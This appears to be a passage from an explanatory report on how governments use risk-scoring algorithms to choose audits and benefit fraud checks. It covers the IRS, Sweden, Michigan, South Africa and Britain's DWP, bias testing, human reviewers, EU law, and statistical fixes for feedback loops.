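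The researchers first compared Black and non-Black claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. In a made-up example, the IRS audits 300 of 10,000 Black claimants and finds that 60 of them underpaid by between $2,000 and $3,000. The researchers estimate from the random audits that 1,000 of the 10,000 underpaid by that much. The audit rate for this group is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 per cent, which they can compare with the rate for non-Black claimants in the same range. In the real data, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate at every level of underpayment, including among people who had not underpaid.

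The researchers also simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They used the randomly audited EITC claimants to stand in for all claimants and selected about 1.45 per cent of them, the same share as the IRS does. In two of the four simulations they made the selection using what the audits had found, as if the IRS could know it in advance, and in the other two they used a model trained to predict it. The table uses the more cautious of their two estimates of race.

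| Claimants selected by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS, in practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Black claimants faced fewer audits than others when the researchers looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind, but more when they looked only for wrongly claimed credits. The results of the second approach came close to what the IRS does in practice. Government documents also describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits.

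The system finds different mistakes under each aim. Credits often depend on children, and Black claimants more often claimed a child they weren't entitled to. Family structure probably contributes to this, because an unmarried partner often can't claim a child who lives in the household, even if he supports the child. The largest underpayments came mainly from people, few of them Black, who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit.

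Changing the aim would raise audit costs nearly tenfold if the IRS did the same number of audits, because the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. Auditing an EITC return with such income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. But the extra underpayment found would be much larger than the extra cost. The simulation leaves out some things an agency might care about, such as whether audits deter other people from cheating, and it measures underpayment detected, not money collected.

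The choice of aim explains only part of the disparity. Even if the IRS only wanted to find wrongly claimed credits and could identify them perfectly, the gap among claimants would be 1.08 percentage points, whereas the actual gap was 1.96. Someone who thinks the IRS is right to prioritize credits would still have to explain the other 0.9 or so points. Elzayn and colleagues found evidence that prediction errors were partly responsible. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming, and records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack the father's details, so a father could wrongly appear unrelated to his child.

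The usual performance figures would not have revealed this. The IRS mainly judged the Dependent Database by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that an audit counts as a change if the taxpayer never answers or sends too little evidence. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the IRS also uses past results to plan new audits, it could keep selecting the kinds of people who don't respond and count each non-response as a success. The Dutch benefits office had a similar problem with missing documents.

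### What the IRS has changed since

The first version of the study appeared in January 2023, and the IRS publicly acknowledged a disparity that May. In September, its commissioner announced fewer postal audits of people claiming refundable credits, an updated risk score and two trials of other selection methods (Werfel, 2023, *Prepared Remarks*). He also said the IRS would use estimates of race only to study past audits, never to choose whom to audit.

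The division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53 per cent, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Over the same period, the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Fewer audits would reduce the harm even if the IRS chose people as before. Halving every claimant's chance of an audit would halve the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants would still face at least 2.9 times the audit rate of others. Only a change in how the IRS selects people could reduce that ratio. The IRS began using the new risk score in 2024. One trial, which began in August 2024, tests the study's main suggestion by using machine learning to find doubtful business expenses on returns that claim credits. A second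 trial uses a machine-learning model meant to compete with the Dependent Database. The IRS has also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, with more success for mothers than for fathers.

It is unclear whether the disparity has shrunk. In 2025 TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing it. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It expected early results from the first trial in June 2025, but it does not appear to have published results from either trial. In January 2025 all six of the GAO's recommendations were still open, including one to calculate the no-change rate without counting unanswered letters.

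The agency's audits also brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as it lost thousands of auditors and other employees, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Having fewer staff makes it harder to move to more complicated audits of business income. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people with the highest and lowest incomes.

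The IRS has also attributed the disparity to dishonest tax preparers who target Black clients and file faulty returns for them. A subcommittee that advised the Treasury could not confirm this. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Black people made up 20 per cent of EITC claimants and 26 per cent of claimants who used high-risk preparers, so Black claimants were about 1.4 times as likely as others to use one. Even if the IRS audited only these preparers' clients, and audited them all at the same rate, Black claimants would be audited at 1.4 times the rate of others, not 2.9 times. Elzayn and colleagues also found no evidence that the use of a tax preparer explained much of the gap.

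### Random investigations in Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to help choose which parents to investigate when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

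The reporters had less access to the model than in Rotterdam, because the agency would not let them examine it. But they did obtain investigation results, which Rotterdam had withheld. The results, from 2017, covered about 6,000 people. The agency had chosen about 1,000 of them at random, and the model had chosen the rest.

The random cases allowed the reporters to compare the false positive rates for women and men. From the model's selections alone, they could have counted how many women it had picked and how many of those had claimed correctly, but calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many women in general had claimed correctly. The reporters could estimate that number from the random sample, though the sample was small. If a group had only 100 people in the sample and 20 of them had made a mistake, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 8 percentage points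 either way.

### The data needed to detect bias

The table shows what an investigator can find out from each kind of data. The data in the first three rows can reveal a difference between ethnic groups only if the investigator also knows or can estimate people's ethnicity.

| Data available | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A working model and realistic cases | Whether changing one characteristic changes the score | Whether the higher score is justified |
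| Outcomes of flagged cases | How often flags are wrong | How many wrong claims the model missed |
| Outcomes and scores of randomly chosen cases | Error rates for the whole population | Mistakes that the inspectors themselves make |
| Race or ethnicity, recorded or estimated | Whether any of these results differ between groups | Why they differ |

In the United States, researchers managed without recorded race because names and neighbourhoods there reveal a lot about race, and because the researchers could test their estimates against voter records. In a less segregated country, or for a group without distinctive names, the upper and lower estimates could be too far apart to be useful. Random cases with reliable outcomes are the hardest data to replace, because no comparable calculation can recover the outcomes of cases that nobody checked.

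An agency also has to make many random checks. Suppose that 21 per cent of one group's claims and 26 per cent of another's are wrong. With 500 random checks in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so an agency could easily miss the difference. With 2,000 in each, the margin is about 2.6 points. Rotterdam typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 high-scoring people a year, so 4,000 random checks would take up roughly three or four years of that work. A small bias may therefore take longer to measure than the model stays in use, though a city can find a large one fairly quickly.

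National agencies have an advantage here, and some already collect the data for other reasons. American law requires the IRS to estimate how much it pays out wrongly in tax credits, which in effect obliges it to audit some EITC returns at random. Outsiders still need permission to use such data and need to know which systems exist. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was exempt from reporting 65 of them publicly because they were either too sensitive or still in research and development.

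## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Agencies that can't fully test a model for bias often cite the official who makes the final decision as a safeguard. If that official notices and overrules wrong flags, a biased score does less harm, and the corrected cases can improve the next version of the model. Some agencies have worked without such a reviewer, and their results give a first indication of how much one helps.

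### Accusations that nobody checked

In October 2013 Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It checked claims against employers' records for discrepancies, using fixed rules, and did not learn from its results. One rule spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 over January and February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March. The program would assign $2,000 of her wages to March, so she would appear to have worked while claiming.

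MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program could record fraud without any official looking at the case. The state demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from people's wages and tax refunds.

Michigan later reviewed the accusations made up to August 2015. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that the program had accused people in 40,195 cases with no human involvement, and that 85 per cent of those accusations, or about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44 per cent, or almost 10,000, were wrong. The two groups of cases may already have differed, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't reliably show how much the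 staff reduced errors. But many false accusations were clearly still made when staff were involved.

A learning system would have been worse. MiDAS repeated its mistakes, but they did not change its rules. If Michigan had trained a model on those 40,195 cases, 85 per cent of its examples of fraud would have been false. The model would have learned to treat an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud, as may have happened with missing documents in the Dutch benefits model. Successful appeals would have corrected the data only if somebody had changed the labels, and people who never appealed would have remained in the records as fraudsters.

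South Africa automated a much larger programme, the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income. The government estimated its target group at about 18.3 million people. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. An official could have learned what a deposit was for by asking the applicant, but regulations passed in 2022 treated the software's verdict as final in many cases, and people could appeal only online.

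Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The bank checks may not explain the whole fall, because the 2022 regulations also allowed only online applications. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026. Gaffley thinks automated decisions can be lawful, but wants governments to monitor whether they comply with the constitution.

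### How people use a score

The cases in Michigan and South Africa are strong reasons to have a reviewer. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that a reviewer is enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems, and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect, since they often accept wrong scores and overrule correct ones.

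Green's more original claim is that requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency can use the requirement to justify a tool that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair, and can blame the front-line official when the tool fails. He would require agencies to produce evidence, before adopting a tool, that staff can oversee it as proposed.

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A model gives each report a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the screen to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's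 approval.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues later studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap was 9 points with staff making the decisions.

Judges in Kentucky added to racial disparity when they overrode risk-based recommendations. From 2011, state law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it by giving a reason. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges in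 whiter, more rural counties changed their practice more, so white defendants benefited more across the state. It also found that the rise in releases was small and that judges gradually returned to their earlier practices.

Experiments can separate deference to a computer from deference to advice in general. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a fictional decision about a teacher's contract. Some were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told that the same prediction came from a human expert. In three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

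In the second experiment, people followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials might become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

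In a larger study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers stop a discriminatory system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated and others got one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. Those with the fair system made decisions that were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some influence.

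These findings can be reconciled because reviewers are better placed to catch a wrong input than a bias in the labels. A hotline worker in Allegheny County has heard the caller's account and can look up the family's records, so a score that doesn't fit the case stands out. Discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and an official who sees one file at a time may not notice it. If a model flags foreign applicants twice as often as others, each flagged application can still contain something that seems to justify a check. The Allegheny staff caught faults in the calculation, but we can infer little from this about whether they could have corrected a model that had learned from biased investigations.

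Adding a score can also leave decisions no better. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw risk scores for some defendants but not others before setting bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the scores alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge alone. The trial had few judges and tested one simple points-based tool, which many American courts use, so it does not contradict the better results of the research model in the New York simulation.

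Working conditions also affect reviewers. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud investigators lean on risk scores and look for familiar patterns because they work under pressure. He wants agencies to test both the model's accuracy and how staff use the tool before deploying it. Too few staff can undermine any safeguard that depends on people. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, attributed errors in the tax authority's crackdown on Child Benefit fraud partly to staffing problems, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

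### Britain's hidden scores

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has tried to stop scores from influencing its reviewers by hiding the scores from them. The first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, takes several weeks to arrive, so new claimants can ask for an advance and repay it from later payments. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

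Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) staff used to meet applicants in person before paying a Universal Credit advance. Fraud rose after applications moved online, and the National Audit Office counted about 100,000 suspected false claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first 18 months. In May 2022 DWP began using a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An official examines the evidence for high-scoring requests and approves or refuses the payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes this procedure.

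The official sees no score and does not know that the model picked the request. DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of 51 freedom of information requests, confirms that staff do not know when they receive one of these random cases.

Officials who can see a model's risk labels can make a worthless model look accurate. Suppose such a model labels 100 requests as high risk and another 100 as low risk, and each group contains 5 fraudulent requests. An official who sees the labels finds all the fraud, but also wrongly refuses 10 honest people in the high-risk group, because the label makes innocent details look suspicious, and 2 in the low-risk group. The records then show 15 refusals against 7, so fraud appears to be about twice as common in the high-risk group. If the official can't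 tell the groups apart, the 12 wrong refusals should divide about equally. The records would then show about 11 refusals in each group, making it clear that the labels don't separate high-risk requests from low-risk ones.

Hiding the score also protects the training data. According to DWP's public transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. If an official refused a request only because of its high score, that request could become an example of fraud in the next version's training data. The low-risk cases matter because if the model had selected every request an official reviewed, the official could treat selection itself as a warning. Dutch benefits officials were in roughly that position. They knew that the model had selected an application but not why.

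This arrangement protects applicants from the model's influence on the official, but not from the official's own prejudice. An official who distrusts foreign documents can refuse honest foreign applicants from both groups, and the model can still be trained on those refusals.

The campaign group Foxglove started investigating a DWP fraud algorithm in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People and planned to challenge it in court, but came to accept that the safeguard worked as DWP described. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reported that staff saw no scores and received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove said it could not prove the algorithm decided any claim, and concluded that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". The score still influences who gets a review, so groups with high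 scores face more demands for evidence even if officials treat every request alike.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

DWP's first analysis of the working model, from February 2024, became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what officials then decided. Redactions hid which groups were worse off. The department had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", because a human always made the decision.

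The department used the existence of a reviewer as a reason not to worry about groups it had not measured, which is close to what Green warned about. The analysis also did not discuss automation bias. Hiding the scores is a good way to address automation bias, but it does not address the missing data. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as quoted in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

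The fuller assessment of July 2025 included the figures. In the table, a value of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral by the model | Likelihood of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
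| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 comes from a very small group, since people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit and made up 0.1 per cent of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more informative. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 applicants aged 35 to 44, and officials refuse 50 of them and approve 50 (these numbers are invented). By the ratios in the table, the model would refer 280 of every 10,000 applicants aged 55 to 65, and officials would refuse about 81 and approve the other 199. An older applicant would therefore be about four times as likely as a younger one to face a check that ended in approval.

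DWP acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it. It called the results for couples good because the model referred them less often than single people and officials also refused them less often. This test checks only the direction of the two differences, not their size. Once referred, couples were only about a quarter as likely as single people to be refused, so if 40 per cent of the flags on single people were right, fewer than 10 per cent of those on couples would be. By that measure, the model did worse for couples than for people aged 55 to 65.

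The second column of ratios also depends on officials being right, because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an official refuses the payment. If officials wrongly refused non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, the model's referrals of non-UK nationals would look more accurate than they were. The nearly equal refusal rates for the two groups could mean that the referrals were about equally accurate, or that officials' harsher treatment of non-UK nationals hid less accurate referrals. DWP would need someone to re-examine a sample of refusals to find out which.

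Nationality is apparently not an input to the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the model. The IMA reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor, and closed its inquiry. But the model still referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so other inputs must be correlated with nationality. They could be proxies for it, or they could reflect a real difference in fraud, including fraud by criminals who pose as foreign claimants.

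Age is the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. Claimants can answer optional questions about the others, but fewer than 70 per cent of those referred by the model did so, which DWP considers too few for a reliable analysis. Amnesty International told MPs that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination".

### What the reviews cost and save

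When the model flagged an applicant and an official then approved them, the median delay was one day. That is mild compared with the harm in Michigan, though a day can matter to someone who needs money for food.

The benefits are modest too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that officials refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the saving at £4.4 million, or roughly £630 per refusal. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost, and it withholds how often it uses the model, so we cannot tell from the refusals how many honest people officials checked and cleared.

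DWP says the model is about three times as effective as a control group. It gets this ratio, 2.9, by comparing the refusal rate among high-risk requests with the rate in a sample that combines high- and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high risk and DWP simply averaged the results, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the sample's refusal rate would be at least half the high-risk rate. DWP presumably weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of each group, but the assessment doesn't specify which.

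Reviews by other DWP teams can have heavier consequences. The Risk Review Team, which uses data matching rather than the advances model, can suspend benefits that people already receive. Currie and Spring cite parliamentary figures from 2022 showing 177,638 suspended claims, of which the department had reinstated 7,221, about 4 per cent. Many of the others may have been fraudulent, since organised gangs targeted Universal Credit during the pandemic, but the figures do not separate fraudulent claims from those of honest people who failed to send the right documents. A reviewer who never hears from a claimant has little chance of discovering a mistake.

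### A live test on existing claims

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing a model on people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff will make all the decisions. These reviews check whether people receive the right amount, so they can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

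The scale is much larger than for advances. By March 2025 about 6,000 staff were carrying out reviews and had examined 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million. DWP expects the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. The NAO noted that staff had found errors in a smaller share of claims than DWP expected, so DWP has a good reason to want better selection of claims for review.

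Hiding the model's role is harder here. The stated purpose of a review is to check a claim that may be wrong, so reviewers have a reason for suspicion even without a score. To learn whether the model finds more errors than random selection would, DWP will need to send reviewers enough randomly chosen claims that they can infer little from a claim being on the list.

Outsiders also need the results by group. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with DWP's earlier statements, since the advances model refers people to an official who checks the request, not to a fraud investigator.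 But the reply gave none of the rates the MP had asked for.

British law gives people specific rights when a significant decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". DWP told parliament in February 2026 that it automates decisions in some areas and tells claimants how to ask for a human review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The department treats the advances model as outside these rules because an official decides every flagged request for an advance. Applicants can appeal a refusal in the usual way, but the department has no separate procedure for questioning the model's role.

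### What EU law requires

The European Union has a similar rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Governments can still automate such decisions if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Police and criminal courts follow a separate directive with a comparable rule.

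Adding a token reviewer may not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff almost always follow a model could be making automated decisions even though an official signs each one. It is less clear whether the article covers a model that only chooses whom to check. If a check delays a payment by one day, the effect may not be significant enough to count, but suspending a benefit probably is.

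The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, and several kinds of system used by police and courts. Models that select tax returns for audit may escape, because the Act's introductory text excludes tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category. Three of the Act's articles bear directly on reviewers, feedback loops and tests for bias:

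- Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Another article obliges agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that result.
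- Article 10 obliges developers to examine their data for bias. As adopted in 2024, it also lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not do. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an agency could train its staff about automation bias without ever testing whether they overrule wrong scores. Green's proposal would require that test. Article 15 may not cover models such as Rotterdam's, which the city retrained every year but which did not learn continuously. Article 10 is broader, because its duty to look for bias applies especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, however often the developer retrains it.

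The permission to use sensitive data removes one legal obstacle for developers who want to test for racial bias. The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act would move the permission to a new article and extend it to organisations that use AI systems. Under either version, an agency that, like DWP, has too few answers about ethnicity would still have to persuade more people to answer or find a reliable way to estimate ethnicity.

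These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

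## Can the loop be broken by design?

The EU's AI Act will require developers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning, but it does not specify how. The easiest remedy uses records an agency already has, as long as the agency knows how likely officials were to look at each case.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues, who used an urn to model patrols, also designed a filter for police data. If police go to an area 90 per cent of the time, the filter drops 90 per cent of the incidents they discover there. In a hypothetical case, an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, with a 10 per cent chance each day of discovering an incident. On average, the officer discovers 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the filter keeps 9 from each.

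| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days on patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of incidents dropped | 90% | 10% |
| Incidents kept | 9 | 9 |
| Weight of each incident, if police drop none | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 100 |

The raw records make A look nine times as bad as B, while the filtered records correctly make them look equal. Filtering works for any split of patrols. Suppose A gets a share p of the patrols and B gets the rest, and λ_A and λ_B are the daily chances of discovering an incident in each. Police then keep p × λ_A × (1 − p) incidents a day from A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p from B. Both amounts contain p(1 − p), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B.

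In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after each discovery and adds a new ball only if the two colours differ. With this filter, the simulated patrols in Oakland settled near the correct shares instead of all going to the busiest region. Reports from the public don't need the filter, because they arrive regardless of where the officer is.

Police could use the filter without the software maker's help, since it changes only the records that go into the program. When Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

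The filter discards 82 of the 100 incidents in the example. Inverse-probability weighting, shown in the last two rows of the table, keeps them all. It counts each incident as 1 divided by the chance that the officer was in that area, so an incident in A counts as 1/0.9 and one in B as 1/0.1. The weighted totals estimate what the officer would have found by being in each area every day. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s. The filter makes the same correction on average, since it keeps incidents from A at one-ninth of the rate for B. Large weights make the estimates more sensitive to chance. If the officer happened to find 13 incidents in B instead of 10, the weighted total for B would rise from 100 to 130.

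Neither method works for an area that police never visit. If A gets every patrol, the filter drops everything found there and has nothing from B to keep, and the weight for B would be 1 divided by zero. Ensign and colleagues avoided this by choosing each day's patrol at random, in proportion to the forecast. In the Los Angeles trial, PredPol put the 20 highest-ranked boxes on the map, so the box ranked 21st could not get a directed patrol. Officers may still have driven through it, but to calculate a weight, police would need to know how often they did. A benefits office that investigates only people above a fixed score has the same problem with everybody below it.

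The filter also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime wherever they go. Suppose they stop more people in A, and so discover crime there on 20 per cent of days instead of 10. They record 180 incidents in A, of which the filter keeps 18, against 9 in B, so A appears to have twice as much crime when the true rates are the same. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate. A benefits office that records an unanswered letter as a breach has the same problem, because weighting can correct for uneven checking but not for officials' wrong conclusions.

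More patrols outside the predicted hotspots might help more than corrections made afterwards. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a police force that concentrated on 50 predicted hotspots, under 105 combinations of assumptions. On average, a measure of how unevenly the forecasts over-policed different districts rose from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent. The chance of discovering crime outside the hotspots explained 69 per cent of the variation in the results, and unfairness grew less when that chance was higher. The 69 per cent is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers varied this chance more widely than the chance of discovering crime inside the hotspots. But the result supports their suggestion that police should send some officers outside the hotspots.

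### The price of random checks

Random checks give every case a known chance of selection, so they solve the problem of areas and people never being checked. They also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and the number of checks needed can be large.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether one group's claims are wrong more often than another's, and the true rates are 5 and 7 per cent. Researchers commonly plan such a test to have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5 per cent significance level, meaning a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of random checks needed in each group is

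n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 is the standard value for the significance level, and 0.84 is the standard value for the power. Telling an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 7 per cent would take about 2,200 checks per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, telling 5 per cent from 6 would take about 8,200 checks per group, and telling 5 per cent from 10 would take about 430.

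With 2,200 checks in each of two groups, inspectors would find about 264 wrong claims and examine more than 4,100 correct ones. An office that makes 1,000 checks a year and selects a tenth of them at random would need 44 years to complete these 4,400 checks. A national agency that makes 100,000 checks a year and selects the same share at random could finish them in six months.

Besides estimating the two error rates, the agency could add the outcomes of these checks to the training data and compare the model's false positive rates between groups. If the model flagged 10 per cent of honest claimants in one group and 13 per cent in the other, a sample of this size would probably reveal the difference. In a group with 50,000 honest claimants, the extra 3 points would mean 1,500 unnecessary investigations each year, so within three years correcting the model would spare more people than the random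 checks had burdened. In a group of 5,000, this would take almost 28 years. A small city would therefore struggle to justify a precise test on these grounds, unless its random checks were much less burdensome than its investigations, for example if they asked for one document instead of requiring a home visit.

A single programme can also combine random and targeted inspections. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) studied this with the IRS, which was auditing about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate total underpayment and choosing others by risk. The researchers treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, so they knew what an audit of any return would find. A computer program then chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit each year and retrained on the results.

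| How the program chose returns | Underpaid tax found over nine years | Average error in estimating underpayment | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Same, but with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Lottery weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

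Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error by more than half. It cost about 5 per cent of the revenue, although the uncertainty ranges for the first three methods overlap. It also led to roughly 100 more fruitless audits out of 5,400.

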